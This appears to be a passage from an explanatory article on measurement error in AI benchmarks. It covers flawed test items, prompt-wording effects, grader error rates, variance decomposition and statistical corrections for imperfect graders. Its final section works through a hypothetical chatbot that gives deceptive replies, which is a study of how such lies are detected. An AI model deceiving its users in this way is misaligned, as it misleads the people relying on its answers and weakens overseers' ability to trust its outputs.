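Rewriting flawed test questions can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that when language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions, the share with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the revised questions had new flaws. It also reports that removing flawed questions from benchmarks changed the ranking of models more than removing random ones did. However, the remaining questions may have differed in difficulty, so the flaws may not explain the whole change.

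If the answer key is wrong, the grader can mark a model's true answer false. Repeated neutral questions may then show that the model believes the answer, and a search may find it in the training text. The tester would record a corpus error, although neither the model nor the text was wrong.

### Wording and format

Messing gave three models multiple-choice questions from MMLU in four wordings, and accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and the software cut them off. He excluded this wording. Scoring the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

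Similarly, *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could read only 44% of one small model's answers to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. Changing the format of the questions changed how many answers the program could read, and therefore the score. This is processing error, like the secretary's misplaced decimal point.

The measured error rate can also stay stable while individual answers change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds that the wording of a prompt strongly affects which questions a model gets wrong on TruthfulQA and other tests. Before tracing particular errors to their sources, a tester should therefore check that they occur under more than one wording.

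### Right once or right every time?

Kelly and colleagues tested the effects of both repetition and wording. Their final test has 136 groups of four similar questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models every question six times.

The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But they averaged only 86% on the main score, which estimates the probability of getting 16 tries right in a row, with four tries at each question in a group.

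To calculate this score, let c be the number of right answers in six tries at one question. The probability that four tries drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is 1 if c is 6, but only 1/3 if c is 5. The team multiplies the results for the four questions, so a single mistake in 24 tries cuts a group's score from 100% to 33%.

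A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

The single-try rate matters more to someone who asks one question, while the consistency score matters more to a company whose software must repeat the same task. Neither estimates how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the team chose questions that models had failed. The failures also include refusals, which are not untrue outputs. Counting refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the decomposition would usually classify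 these as residual errors.

### Total Evaluation Error

Messing's framework, Total Evaluation Error, estimates how much a score depends on choices the tester could reasonably have made differently. Its statistical model starts with an average score and adds an adjustment for each question, prompt wording, grader and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the language model picks tokens). Other adjustments cover combinations, such as a grader that is unusually strict about one question. The remainder is noise, including differences between repeated runs.

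With N questions, V wordings and M graders, a simplified version of the variance is

variance of the score = σ²(questions)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(graders)/M + σ²(questions × graders)/(N × M) + other terms

Suppose the variance between questions is 0.16, the variance between graders is 0.0004, and the other terms are zero. Graders' average scores then typically differ from their mean by two percentage points. The results are as follows.

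| Design | Usual standard error | Standard error including graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one grader | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 questions, one grader | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, three graders | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

Adding 9,000 questions helps less than adding two graders, and it makes the usual standard error more misleading. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, Messing found that the usual 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

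A tester estimates the variances by running a small pilot study that combines several questions, wordings, graders and temperatures. The tester can then put other values of N, V and M into the equation to project how precise a different design would be and decide where to spend money.

Messing tried this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which graders decide whether a model's reply is acceptable. The study used 141 replies from four models, three language models as graders, and five wordings of the grading prompt. The variance of the average score came from these sources:

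| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some graders were stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Replies differed within a type of hazard | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreed about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Graders reacted differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | About 6% |

Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. In this study and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large.

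The best change depends on the test. MMLU needs no language model as a grader, and about 80% of its variance came from differences between questions. For MMLU, the projection favored adding questions first, and adding wordings only when there were no more questions to add.

These calculations measure how reliable a score is. They don't establish which grader is correct or whether the questions cover the right subject. If three graders all mark the same myth as true, they will agree and produce a precise but wrong score.

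Graders do share mistakes of this kind. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate math lessons from transcripts. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings gave a worse guide to how much pupils learned. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, averaging over graders and wordings raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. Judging a lesson from a transcript is harder than checking a fact such as a birthday, so graders of factual answers may share fewer mistakes, but testers need labels from outside the group of graders to find out.

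### How often are graders wrong?

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 cases that an automatic checker had flagged as hallucinations. Only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the checker, and the remaining 87 involved differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

Graders also reject acceptable answers in tests with pictures. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a language model reviewed answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. On one test it accepted 28% to 48% of them, and counting those as correct would raise models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On another test it accepted at most 4%. The reviewing model could be wrong too, but the difference suggests that a grader's reliability on one test doesn't carry over to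 another.

Errors from the test itself can be larger than the improvements it is supposed to detect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more accurate. Changing the grader or the source of evidence affected the results more than any of the training methods did.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A tester who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of untrue answers, s the share of untrue answers that the grader catches, and f the share of true answers that it wrongly flags. The observed share p is then

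p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of untrue answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 52.9% |

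In a test with 1,000 answers and an observed rate of 20%, the grader has flagged about 159 untrue answers and 41 true ones, and missed about 18 untrue answers. False alarms alone would produce an observed rate of 5% even if every answer were true. With this grader, the observed rate is too high when the actual rate of untrue answers is below one-third and too low when it is above.

To estimate s and f, people label a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this sample. If people label 200 true and 200 untrue answers, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

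[p(1 − p)/1,000 + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/200 + θ² s(1 − s)/200] / (s − f)²

If we correct for the grader's errors, an observed rate of 20% becomes an estimated true rate of 17.6%, with a margin of about 4.2 points. The margin would be 2.5 points if we ignored those errors. For an observed rate of 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

The labels can be wrong too, especially where the right answer is debatable. Xu and colleagues suggest giving two other people the same instructions as the model and measuring how often they disagree with the reference labels. When the grader disagrees with one person's label, the cause may be an ambiguous question more than a bad grader.

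The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the labeled sample as in the rest of the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a grader's error rates from 164 labeled pairs of items and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that its correction depends on this assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when testers compare models. The quantity s − f, which is 0.85 in our example, measures how well a grader separates right from wrong answers. When one grader marked biology questions, it was 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model and only 0.09 for answers from a Gemma model. The correction divides by s − f, so a value this small greatly magnifies any error. In one comparison, using the same grader error rates for both models produced a confident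 result in favor of the wrong model.

### What happens to small components?

Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are deceptive. A lie detector that again catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 27 of the 30 and about 49 of the other 970. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged replies would be false alarms. With 200 labeled examples of each kind, the corrected estimate would be 3% with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the tester couldn't rule out that the chatbot never lies.

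Comparing a statement with a belief adds another source of error because the grader can misread either one. If belief is measured with a single neutral question, and the grader misreads 2% of statements and 2% of answers to that question, about 4% of honest replies will look like lies, which is more than the 3% of replies that really are lies. MASK's automated process matched hand labels in 86.4% of cases, which may be accurate enough to detect a lie rate of 40% but not one of 3%.

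Having people review every reply the detector flags would take less work than labeling thousands more replies. They would check about 76 replies and confirm 27 lies. Dividing 27 by the detector's catch rate of 90% gives an estimate of 30 lies, and the margin falls to about 1.1 points. The reviewers would also need to see the chatbot's answers to neutral questions.

A change in a small component can be easier to measure than the component's size. If retraining stops all 30 lies, the number of flagged replies falls from about 76 to 50. Dividing the difference by 0.85 gives the correct answer, 30, because the false alarms largely cancel out. But if the retrained chatbot's style also raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, the detector will flag 70 replies, and the tester will conclude that retraining stopped only about six lies. The tester can avoid this mistake by labeling a sample of replies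 from each version.
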